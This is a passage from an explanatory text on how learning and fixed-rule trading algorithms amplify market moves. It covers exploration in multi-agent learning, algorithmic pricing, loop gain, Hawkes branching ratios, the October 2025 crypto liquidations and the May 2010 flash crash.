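Geng and colleagues had two agents, each with its own policy and value estimates, play a version of Matching Pennies. One player wins if the two choices match, and the other wins if they don't. The roles swap in a second state, and one player's choices determine when the state changes. Without exploration, agents that weighted future rewards heavily learned chaotically, so changing the starting probabilities by 0.001 eventually produced quite different paths. With an exploration strength of 0.1, learners from all ten starting points tested settled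 on choosing each side half the time.

Exploration has this effect because it makes agents forget. The paper tracks z, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions, which measures how strongly an agent prefers one over the other:

dz/dt = D − ηz

D is the current difference in value between the two actions, and η (eta) is the exploration strength. Without exploration, an agent adds up past differences and none of them fade. Exploration makes an old advantage fade over a time of about 1/η, so the agent keeps a strong preference for an action only while that action keeps earning more. A resting point is stable when η is larger than the rate at which small deviations would otherwise grow. In the trading-time game, that rate is exactly 0.5 at the even mix, which gives the stability border at η = 0.5 found above.

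The other test was a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Any defection also ruined the shared environment, and the players then earned nothing for 20 rounds on average. At an exploration strength of 0.5, about half of the possible starting points led to cooperation. At 1.5, all of them did except the extremes where an agent never tries one of the actions. At 3 and 5.5, the agents explored so much that they cooperated less.

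Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a grid, each playing an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used one neural network, trained on their pooled experience. The temperature, which controls how much the agents explore, fell gradually over 95,000 steps. Weng and Lee then switched learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 more steps at a low temperature, repeating each setting with 30 random seeds. Hotter early training reduced cooperation in these final steps, even though the agents were by then exploring little. It also brought the network's estimated values for cooperating and defecting closer together, until they were nearly equal.

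| | Geng and colleagues | Weng and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Two, each with its own policy | 900 using one network |
| What an agent observes | The state of the environment | Its own and four neighbours' last actions |
| Later cost of defecting | A ruined environment | None built into the game |
| Exploration | Constant | Falls during training |
| Effect on cooperation | Helps, then hurts | Hurts |

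These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because learners can become stable without cooperating. Both groups of learners settled down, but Weng and Lee's settled on a bad outcome. Geng and colleagues also found that too much exploration undermines cooperation. Anastassacos and colleagues found the same with agents that learned separately and chose their own partners. With more exploration, those agents learned to cooperate sooner but cooperated less overall. Too little exploration also held cooperation back.

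The shared network probably explains much of the remaining difference. When Weng and Lee split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, cooperation no longer fell steadily as exploration rose, and it partly recovered at high levels. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so the researchers had to count 15% cooperation as success, compared with 55% for the single network.

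Missing information also mattered, because an agent that saw a neighbour defect could not tell whether the neighbour was exploring or had settled on defecting. When Weng and Lee let each agent observe both the current temperature and the progress of training, cooperation held steady and even rose slightly as exploration increased. Adding just one of these helped over a limited range. The other obvious possible explanation is that defecting led to future losses, which gave Geng and colleagues' agents a reason to cooperate that the 900 agents lacked. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time in the same game.

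The grid also adds a caveat to the encouraging findings about sparse networks. Each agent had only four neighbours, yet one agent's trials could influence all the others through the model they trained together. If many firms rented the same continuously trained trading model, their agents would still affect each other's learning, even in separate markets.

### Crediting the wrong cause

Learners that explore at the same time can also misjudge the effects of their own actions. Suppose a shop charges $10 and has 100 customers. If it alone raises its price to $11, it keeps 90 customers and its revenue falls from $1,000 to $990. If a rival raises its price on the same day, the shop keeps 96 customers and its revenue rises to $1,056. A pricing program that ignores the rival's change will underestimate how many customers the shop would lose by raising its price alone.

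In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) simulated pricing algorithms that tested different prices without taking account of what competitors charged. When sales were noisy, prices ended up near the competitive level. When each test gave a clear result, the algorithms' experiments became correlated and prices rose above that level, even though the sellers had no contact. Similar algorithms that get similar results tend to try the same price next, and when there is little noise, nothing breaks the pattern.

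Lillo and Macrì (2026), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, report that Lambin traced high prices to programs exploring at the same time and updating their estimates slowly. The high prices occurred even when the programs had no memory of past play and were designed to seek only immediate profit, so the prices could not have depended on threats to punish a rival for undercutting.

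The error can be in either direction. The correlated buyers in the earlier example would overestimate their own price impact and trade too little, while the shops underestimate how much a higher price costs them and charge too much.

Lillo and Macrì studied the same question in trading. Two agents each had to sell 100 shares in ten steps, starting from a price of $10. Every share sold lowered the price by a tenth of a cent for both. Each agent saw the time, the price and its own remaining shares, but nothing about the other agent. They trained for 5,000 rounds, exploring at random at first and then gradually less, and the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times at each of three noise levels.

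At the Nash equilibrium, both agents hurry to sell early, before the other pushes the price down. Their combined costs are lowest if both sell ten shares at every step. With almost no noise, most pairs of learners settled between these two outcomes, paying less than at the Nash equilibrium. With moderate noise, about half did. In most of the other runs, one agent sold faster and saved money at the slower one's expense.

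Noise matters here because an agent cannot tell whether the price fell by chance or because the other agent sold. Other results suggest that learning at the same time matters too. A learner facing an agent that always played the Nash strategy found that strategy as well, but two agents learning together drifted away from it toward selling evenly, including when their exploration started out centred on it. Lillo and Macrì did not measure what the agents had inferred about their own price impact, so wrong attribution is only one possible explanation. They also do not call the behaviour collusion, because they found no clear sign that the agents punished each other for deviating.

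Selling at an even pace doesn't destabilise this simulated market. The total sold is fixed, so the price falls by 20 cents on average whether or not sellers spread out their orders. Spreading them out may do subtler harm by making the price take longer to reflect how much sellers have to sell.

### Small games and real markets

Unlike real markets, the games in this section have fixed payoffs and a fixed set of players who move in rounds. The execution game also assumes that price impact never fades and, as Park and Van Roy do, that it is proportional to order size. A regulator therefore can't infer anything about a real exchange from the exact thresholds, such as a temperature of 0.5. The more general lessons probably carry over better: learners can settle in several different ways, the path they took matters, and correlated trials mislead them.

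Real markets also contain many programs that do not learn while they trade. These programs may make learning steadier, because a learner facing fixed opponents has a fixed target, as the lone learner in the execution game did.

These results are hard to apply to a crash, mainly because the agents learn slowly. The execution agents needed 5,000 rounds of training, which is about 20 years at one large sale per trading day. Agents that update after every small order could learn much faster, but most of the theory describes their long-run behavior, not what they do in the next five minutes. Slow learning can still create the conditions for a crash by teaching many agents to offer less when prices fall, or to sell at the same moment. Once prices are falling quickly, the programs' existing responses will usually matter more than anything they learn during the fall.

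## How fixed-rule programs amplify a price move

A fixed-rule program responds to the same prices and orders the same way every time, whatever happened after its earlier trades. The rule usually makes sense for the trader who uses it, but combining many such rules is dangerous because one program's sale can be another program's signal to sell.

### Five common reactions

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Someone who bought at $10.00 might choose $9.95 to limit the loss. When the price touches $9.95, the instruction typically becomes a market order. That sale may push the price down to $9.90 and trigger another trader's stop-loss. If many traders choose the same round number, a single trade can trigger all their orders at once.

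Forced liquidation affects traders who use borrowed money. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. Its lender's margin requirement is that the fund's own money cover at least 10% of the position. If the shares fall 1%, the fund loses $1 million and has $9 million of its own left. That supports only $90 million of shares, so the fund has to sell $9 million of the $99 million it still holds, about 9% of its shares, into a falling market.

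Some funds aim for a steady level of risk by holding fewer shares when recent price swings are larger. A fund that holds $100 million of shares when annual volatility is 10% would sell $20 million of them if volatility rose to 12.5%. It would also sell after a sharp rise in prices, since that increases volatility too. Funds that recalculate once a day amplify falls that last for days more than falls that last for minutes.

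Market makers' programs track incoming orders and the market makers' holdings. After a run of selling, a market maker owns more than it wants, so its program lowers its bids or cancels them. Other traders' sales then move the price further, even if the market maker sells nothing. In the invented order book from earlier, buyers bid for 300 shares at $9.99 and 400 at $9.98, so a sale of 400 shares lowers the bid by one cent. If market makers cancel bids for half the shares at each price, the same sale uses up both lines and leaves 50 shares to sell below $9.98.

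An arbitrage program carries a price move from one market to another. If futures on a share index drop by 0.3% and the shares have not moved, the program buys the futures and sells the shares. Its purchases slow the fall in the futures, but its sales push down share prices, which can set off stop-loss orders and forced liquidations among people who never trade futures.

Programs that execute large orders can also amplify a price move. A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume, as one did in May 2010, sells faster when other programs trade more.

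### Loop gain

Loop gain, g, is the size of one round of reactions divided by the size of the round that caused it. If a 0.10% fall leads programs to sell enough to push the price down by another 0.06%, g is 0.6. The next round is 0.036%, and so on. For a first move m, the total is

S = m + mg + mg² + mg³ + …

Multiplying the series by g gives the same series without its first term, so gS = S − m. Rearranging gives the total move for any g below 1:

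S = m / (1 − g)

| Loop gain | Total fall after a first fall of 0.10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.3 | 0.14% |
| 0.6 | 0.25% |
| 0.9 | 1.00% |
| 0.95 | 2.00% |

At a gain of 1 or more, the rounds do not shrink and the formula no longer applies. If g is 1.1, a first fall of 0.10% grows to a total fall of 5.7% by the twentieth round. The price keeps falling until a trading halt or price limit stops it, the programs run out of things to sell, or new buyers step in.

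An estimate of g is the dollar amount of selling that a 1% fall sets off, multiplied by the percentage fall in price per dollar sold. If a 1% fall leads to $30 million of sales, and each $10 million of sales lowers the price by 0.2%, then g is 0.6.

When several groups of programs respond to the same price, their gains add up. If stop-loss orders and forced liquidations each contribute 0.3, together they turn a 0.10% fall into a 0.25% fall. Adding a third group with the same gain deepens the fall to 1.00%. On its own, that third group would have turned 0.10% into only 0.14%, so a firm that tests its program in isolation could easily miss most of the harm it does. Traders who buy when the price falls lower the total gain.

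A single small exploratory order is unlikely to cause a crash while g is below 1. The order for 0.01% of daily volume moved the price by at most about 0.02%, which would grow to 0.2% at g = 0.9. If 100 learners send that order together, the price first moves 0.2%, and amplification brings the total to 2%. A small order is most dangerous when g is near or above 1, or when the price is just above a level where many stop-loss orders are waiting.

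The formula assumes that g stays the same from round to round, but in a real market it changes. Stop-loss orders make it jump at particular prices. It rises as order books thin and falls as the most heavily indebted traders finish selling.

### The $23 million book

In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon ran a loop with a gain above 1 for more than a week. The biologist Michael Eisen describes the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A colleague of his went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, and found used copies starting at $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91.

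The sellers of the new copies were profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, according to Eisen's post as quoted in Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If bordeebook starts the day at $100.00, profnath moves to $99.83, and bordeebook then moves to $99.83 × 1.270589, or $126.84. Each day's increase is therefore about 1.27 times the previous day's.

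The multipliers fit the recorded prices. If profnath charges $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's rule gives a price of about $2.2 million, and ten more daily cycles raise it to $23.7 million. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Each rule was reasonable on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it did not have the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order, and Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* repeats this guess. Prices would have drifted down if bordeebook's markup over profnath's price had been less than about 0.17%.

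According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, somebody at profnath eventually noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed to $134.97. Neither program had a maximum price. The programs repriced once a day, which gave people time to notice, but at one cycle a second the price would have gone from $134.97 to the peak in under a minute.

The booksellers' loop used up no money or stock, because prices could rise without anyone buying a book. Traders have limited money and holdings, so a cascade among them eventually ends even if no rule stops it.

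### Liquidity spirals

In a financial market, the gain can rise while prices are falling. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, explain this with a model in which the traders who normally absorb other people's selling depend on borrowed money. When borrowing becomes harder, these traders buy less and the market becomes less liquid, which can make borrowing harder still.

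In a loss spiral, falling prices reduce the traders' own money, so they have to sell, which lowers prices further, as in the example of the fund with $100 million of shares. In a margin spiral, lenders add to the selling by asking for more margin after a sharp fall. They do this because they may be unable to tell whether bad news or a temporary shortage of buyers caused the fall, and volatile days tend to follow volatile days. The fund in the example had $9 million of its own money left and had to sell $9 million of shares. If its lender also raises the margin from 10% to 12%, its own $9 million supports only $75 million of shares, and the fund has to sell $24 million.

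The algebra matches the loop-gain formula. When the traders lose a dollar in this model, the price moves by 1/(k − l). Without any spiral, it would move by 1/k. The term l combines the size of the position the traders already hold with the extra margin that lenders demand as the price falls. Expanding the fraction gives

1/(k − l) = 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

Each term represents one trip around the loop, so the loop gain is l/k. Large existing positions and margins that respond strongly to falling prices both raise the gain. Together, the two spirals move the price by more than the sum of their separate effects, for the same reason that the third group of programs had such a large effect in the earlier example.

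Margins can also steady a market. If lenders know that a price is only temporarily low, they expect the trader to profit from the rebound and may ask for less margin. In the model, this makes l smaller or even negative.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen also show how a small loss can cause a sudden drop in price. In their numerical example, an asset is worth 120, and the market can settle either at that price or at about 94. After the traders lose 150 units of wealth, they can no longer finance enough purchases to keep the price at 120, so the market can only settle at a low price.

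The crash of October 1987 had several of these features. Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote an official report that thirteen of the New York Stock Exchange's specialist units, which acted as its market makers, had no buying power left by the end of 19 October. That month, the margin on a stock-index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. This evidence shows that market makers ran short of funding in the crash, but not how much of the fall the shortage caused.

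### Similar portfolios in August 2007

A liquidity spiral can also spread through a group of similar portfolios while the overall stock market hardly moves. Quantitative long/short funds use statistical models to choose shares, buying those they expect to do well and selling short those they expect to do badly. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. Because the funds hold both kinds of position, gains and losses from general market moves roughly cancel out.

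Suppose a fund has $250 million of its own money, $1 billion of purchased shares and $1 billion of short positions. Another fund with the same positions quickly closes them. Its sales lower the price of the purchased shares by 1%, and its purchases raise the price of the shorted ones by 1%. The first fund loses $20 million, or 8% of its own money. To keep each side at four times its own money, it now has to sell $70 million of the shares it owns and buy back $90 million of those it shorted. These trades push prices further in the same directions, causing losses for other funds with the same positions.

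Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, think something like this caused the record losses at several such funds in the week of 6 August 2007. They suspect that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to liquidate a portfolio quickly, perhaps to meet a lender's demand for more margin, and that its losses then put pressure on similar portfolios. They report that Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so the risk models behind the figure were clearly wrong. They may have missed how many other funds held the same positions.

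In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to look for forced selling. They identified a short unwind on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. They also simulated a fast market-making strategy, which lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after. They concluded from this that market makers suddenly withdrew money starting on 8 August.

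If that is right, the liquidation came first and the withdrawal worsened its effects. But Khandani and Lo inferred both events from simulated portfolios and price data, not from the funds' own trading records, and they call their account a conjecture.

### Counting reactions with the Hawkes model

The loop gain of a whole market is hard to measure because nobody can see which trade caused which. The Hawkes model offers a way to estimate something similar from timing alone. Seismologists use it for earthquakes, where one shock makes others more likely for a while. In a market, the events are trades or price changes:

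λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected number of events per second at time t, and μ is the rate at which outside causes, such as news, produce them. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The function φ describes how much each event raises the rate and how quickly that effect fades.

The total area under φ is the branching ratio, n, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. Those events trigger others, so a single outside event leads to a cluster with an average size of

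1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

When the branching ratio n is 0.8, the average cluster has five events, four of which are reactions to earlier events. The branching ratio is therefore also the share of all events that are reactions.

The branching ratio and loop gain have similar formulas but measure different things. The branching ratio counts events, and the simplest version of the model ignores their size and direction. A small price rise after a large fall counts as a triggered event, even though it reduces the total move. A ratio of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that a 0.10% fall will grow to 1%. The model can also count the pieces of one trader's large order as reactions by several traders.

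### How close to 1 are real markets?

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted the model to 24 million changes in the midpoint price of E-mini futures. They used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that the effect of each event fades exponentially. The branching ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, which they linked to the growth of algorithmic trading. During the crash of 6 May 2010, it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. The ratio barely changed on 27 April 2010, when a downgrade of Greece's debt led to a price fall of similar size.

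Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found a ratio close to 1 in the same market throughout 1998–2011. They fitted the model to two months of data at a time and let the effect of each event fade much more slowly. To explain the disagreement, they simulated data with a true ratio of 1 and reactions that sped up over the years, as they had in the real market. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to these data, the estimated ratio was below 1 and rising. That method's 30-minute window misses slow reactions, so the estimate rises as reactions get faster.

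Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that long windows have a worse problem because they mix quiet and busy periods. Fitting a model with a constant background rate to such a window makes the busy periods look like chains of reactions. In one of their tests, the estimated ratio was near 1 even though no event triggered another.

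A rough calculation shows how large this error can be. In the Hawkes model, the variance of event counts across many long windows, divided by their mean, is 1/(1 − n)². *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) uses this kind of relation to estimate n quickly. Suppose the events are unrelated, so the true value of n is zero, but half the windows average 100 events and the other half average 300. The overall mean is 200 and the variance is 10,200, which gives an estimate of n = 0.86.

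Later work mostly supports values below 1. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) let the background rate vary and found that the ratio was usually far from 1 in both E-mini futures and the euro–dollar exchange rate. Holding the background rate constant raised the estimate by as much as 0.3 in windows spanning days. *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks* (Wehrli and Sornette, 2022) estimated that feedback amplifies outside disturbances about fivefold in equity futures and twofold in exchange rates. In the simple cluster formula, these factors correspond to ratios of 0.8 and 0.5. Sornette co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent evidence in the dispute.

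Estimates of triggering also depend on what counts as an event. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight US stocks using a data feed that combines quotes from more than a dozen exchanges. The quotes arrive at slightly different times, so the feed often records one price move as two changes less than a millisecond apart. About half of the recorded changes in stocks with a one-cent spread came from such splits. Fits to the raw data gave about three times as much triggering within a second as fits to cleaned data. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this problem does not explain the earlier disagreement.

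When the ratio n is very close to 1, the data may not be enough to show how far from 1 it is. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality*, suggests a simple check, which is to multiply the number of events by (1 − n)². If the result is around 1, there is too little data to tell. A million events with an estimate of 0.999 give a result of 1, so the average cluster might contain 500 events or 2,000, and the data could not show which.

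For E-mini futures, a ratio of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 over periods of minutes seems better supported than a permanent value of 1. Hardiman and colleagues agree that short-term reactions increased, and these reactions matter most in a cascade that lasts minutes.

It is less clear that stress generally raises the ratio. Filimonov and Sornette estimated that it did in May 2010. But *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) found that about 95% of order flow in a power market was a reaction to earlier orders, with little difference between calm and stressed periods.

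### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid publishes every forced sale, so researchers can estimate loop gain from the sales themselves. Its customers trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Traders can hold large positions with little money of their own, and software closes a position when its margin runs too low.

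On 10 October 2025, crypto prices fell sharply after news about tariffs, and the fall set off the largest wave of such liquidations on record. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, found forced sales on Hyperliquid at bitcoin prices from about $122,700 down to $100,700 between 9 and 11 October. Of the forced selling after the crash began, about 88% came in the first 30 minutes.

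In that half hour, each 1% fall set off about $59 million of forced sales through the order book, and sales of that size lowered the price by another 0.2%. The loop gain was therefore about 0.2, up from 0.03 the day before. A second method was to divide the total of $733 million over the next 15.7 hours by the $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour. The ratio of 1.14 implies a gain of about 0.12.

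Both estimates may be too low. The first relies on an estimate that a dollar of forced selling moved the price only a third as much during the crash as on the previous day, even though the price impact implied by Hyperliquid's quotes rose several-fold. With the previous day's figure, the gain would have been about 0.6. The second counts everything in the first half hour as the initial shock, although a chain of automatic liquidations could run through many rounds in that time. Both also cover only one exchange, while forced sales on other exchanges were pushing down the same coins.

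Hyperliquid's rules probably helped limit the amplification. A backstop absorbed 63% of the forced sales, so they never reached the order book. In the worst minute, 21:19 UTC, the exchange liquidated $641 million of positions, and only $64 million of that went through the book.

When liquidated traders' losses exceed their own money and the exchange's reserves, many crypto exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes the positions of traders on the winning side. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) estimates that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way on 10 October, mostly within five minutes. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that several exchanges exhausted their insurance funds and did the same. Auto-deleveraging keeps sales out of the order book, but it can lead to further sales later. For example, a trader who owns bitcoin and has a short position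 as protection may lose the short position and then decide to sell the bitcoin.

Binance, a larger exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, according to Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), so nobody can repeat the Hyperliquid measurement there from public data. Binance reimbursed $283 million after the crash, according to a report by the data firm Amberdata cited in the paper.

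Loop gain was also a poor warning sign. Garcia Seuma compared estimates of loop gain before price falls with how much those falls then grew, including in seven major crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025. The formula predicts that falls with a higher gain beforehand should grow more, but Garcia Seuma found no reliable relationship. One reason is that the two parts of the estimate tended to offset each other. When sales moved the price more, a given fall tended to force fewer sales.

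## The flash crashes of May 2010 and October 2014

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash that September. The report drew on an early version of a study of E-mini futures by Kirilenko and colleagues, and the later version quotes the report's timeline at length. Researchers still disagree about which factors contributed most to the crash.

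### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

Traders were nervous before the May 2010 crash began. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) blamed worsening economic news from Europe and added that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned against a fall. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking.

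Only two other single-day selling programs in the previous twelve months had been at least as large, and the same fund company ran one of them. That time, according to the staff report, the company combined manual orders with several algorithms that accounted for price, time and volume. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

The 2011 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues gives the E-mini price at the main turning points:

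| Time | Event | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The fund company's program starts selling | 1,127.75 |
| 2:45:27 | Heavy selling continues with few buyers left | 1,070.00, then 1,062.00 |
| 2:45:28 | A burst of trades triggers an automatic pause | 1,056.00 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | 1,056.75 |
| 3:06:00 | The price is almost back where it started | 1,123.75 |

For the first few minutes, there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and longer-term investors all bought contracts. Arbitrage programs also bought futures, while selling the underlying shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the same index. This moved part of the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

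At about 2:41, high-frequency traders began selling what they had bought, so they were competing with the fund company's program for the remaining buyers. They also traded rapidly with one another, in what the staff report called a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, by the report's count, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

At 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. A program selling 9,000 contracts a minute would use up that many bids in seven seconds.

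The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, had a safeguard called Stop Logic that paused trading if the next trade would take the price more than 6 index points outside its recent range. The next E-mini trade would have lowered the price by 6.5 points, so Stop Logic stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds. Traders could still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. After five more seconds of small movements, the price began to rise rapidly.

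The timing suggests the pause helped, and in their 2014 draft Kirilenko and colleagues called for wider use of short pauses. But we can't tell from a single episode whether buyers would have returned at a slightly lower price without the pause.

### A share for one cent

Individual shares took longer to recover than the futures. Many firms' automated systems had paused when prices moved too far, and the people in charge had to decide whether it was safe to resume. Some firms returned but offered much worse prices, and others stayed out. Stop-loss orders from small investors kept arriving when there were few buyers.

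Some of these orders traded against stub quotes. A stub quote is a bid or offer that market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote, at a price so far from the current one that they don't expect it to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had cost about $40 earlier that afternoon, briefly traded for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

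As the markets closed, exchange officials agreed on a common rule for undoing these trades. The SEC reported that they would cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. An early count found 286 affected securities, and the final staff report raised the number to 326. Any cutoff would have been arbitrary. Under this one, an investor whose $40 share sold for $16 got it back, but one whose share sold for $17 did not.

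Many of the cancelled trades were in ETFs, which initially puzzled the SEC. Madhavan later found that the ETFs that fell to stub quotes tended to be those whose trading was spread more thinly across venues.

### Volume as a signal to sell

The fund company presumably tied its program to trading volume because high volume usually means that there are many buyers, which should make it easy to sell 9% of that volume. But volume also rises when one high-frequency trader sells a contract to another, who sells it to a third, even though no long-term buyer has bought it.

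If the market trades 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 9% of that, or 1,800, in the next minute. If intermediaries raise volume to 100,000 by trading contracts among themselves, it sells 9,000. The program's sales give intermediaries more contracts to trade with each other, which can raise volume again.

A simple model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let B be the number of contracts that other traders would exchange each minute without the program. Let k be the number of times each contract that the program sells changes hands within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If volume was V in the last minute, the next minute's volume is

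B + 0.09 × k × V

As long as k is below about 11, volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09k). With B at 20,000, the results are:

| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 36,000 | 3,300 |
| 9 | 105,000 | 9,500 |
| 12 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The quantity 0.09k is a loop gain for volume instead of price. With three such programs in the same market, each selling 9% of volume, the threshold at which the total gain reaches 1 falls from about 11 changes of hands to fewer than 4.

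Kirilenko and colleagues found that nearly eight times as many contracts traded per minute during the crash as earlier in the day. Much of this increase came from investors' own sales and purchases, so the figure doesn't measure how strong the volume loop was.

The loop also cannot explain the whole fall, because the program sold faster while prices were recovering. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. According to the staff report, it finished selling the remaining 40,000 at about 2:51, or around 7,000 a minute. By then there were enough buyers to absorb these sales. Setting the program to stop after the price had fallen by a certain amount would still have been a sensible precaution.

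### How much did the large seller explain?

The joint staff report treats the 75,000-contract program as the event that set off the crash, in a market with little liquidity left. The program produced the biggest one-day change in any E-mini trader's position since the start of the year. The timing also fits, since the steep fall in futures began after the program started.

But the fund company was one of many sellers. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the accounts that sold consistently through the day, which they called fundamental sellers, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, about 15 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. The program's 35,000 contracts were less than half of that total. Fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000, and traders without a consistent pattern bought most of the remaining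 30,000.

The balance between buying and selling changed over the next 23 minutes, as the price rebounded. Fundamental sellers sold more than 110,000 contracts net, and fundamental buyers bought more than 110,000. Selling was still heavy, so the price probably recovered because low prices attracted buyers.

The square-root rule gives another way to judge the program's role. High-frequency traders' 1.455 million contracts were almost a third of the day's volume, so the total was at least 4.4 million. The program sold 35,000 contracts before the pause, under 1% of that total. By the earlier estimate, an order of this size moves the price by about 0.2%. Tripling the volatility assumed there raises this to only about half a percent, far less than the E-mini's 6.4% fall.

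The rule may not hold for an order sent so quickly into such a thin market. But the fall was more than ten times the higher estimate, so other sellers and automated reactions probably caused much of it.

Analysts even disagree about how aggressively the program sold. The market data firm Nanex argued that it never sent orders that would trade at once. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were limit orders and half were market orders. Limit orders may push the price down less directly than market orders, but they still add to the visible supply, which can prompt other programs to sell.

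### The same trading pattern in a falling market

Kirilenko and colleagues describe the role of high-frequency traders differently across versions of their study. In the 2011 draft, they conclude that the traders made volatility worse. In the 2014 draft, they keep this conclusion and argue that the traders did so by demanding to trade ahead of everyone else. In the published 2017 paper, they emphasize that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

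This was mainly a change of emphasis. In the 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues had already found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days, taking liquidity just before the price moved and keeping their holdings small. On a calm day the resulting trades roughly balance out, but on 6 May keeping holdings small meant selling into a falling market. A program can therefore make a crash worse while trading as it usually does.

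The 2014 draft describes the mechanism in more detail, using an example in which sellers are about to use up the last 100 contracts that buyers want at the best price. A high-frequency trader sells to those buyers first, then posts a new quote at the next price. The price moves a few milliseconds sooner than it otherwise would, and slower traders get a worse deal. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts before a price change. They argue that when prices are falling, this behaviour speeds up the fall, and higher volatility then makes the fast traders act even sooner.

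In the 2017 paper, Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in traders' holdings with price changes, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, while market makers did the opposite. During the crash, this relationship stayed the same for high-frequency traders but changed for market makers, which suggests that the market makers, who were slower, departed from their usual behaviour.

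High-frequency traders also held too few contracts to have stopped the crash by keeping what they bought. In the 2011 draft, the 16 high-frequency accounts rarely held more than 3,000 contracts between them, while fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. In the published paper, the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The paper selected these accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so the selection did not guarantee that their holdings would be small on the day itself.

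These findings explain how fast trading programs can deepen a price fall they did not start. They explain much less about why long-term buyers took so long to arrive, or why some shares fell to a cent, because the records cover only one futures contract on one exchange.

### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen put more emphasis on arbitrage. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarize it, their argument is that the usual link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery.

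Arbitrage normally lets someone who sells a large block of futures reach buyers in both markets. If the arbitrage programs stop, only buyers in the futures market can absorb the sale, so the same number of contracts moves the futures price further.

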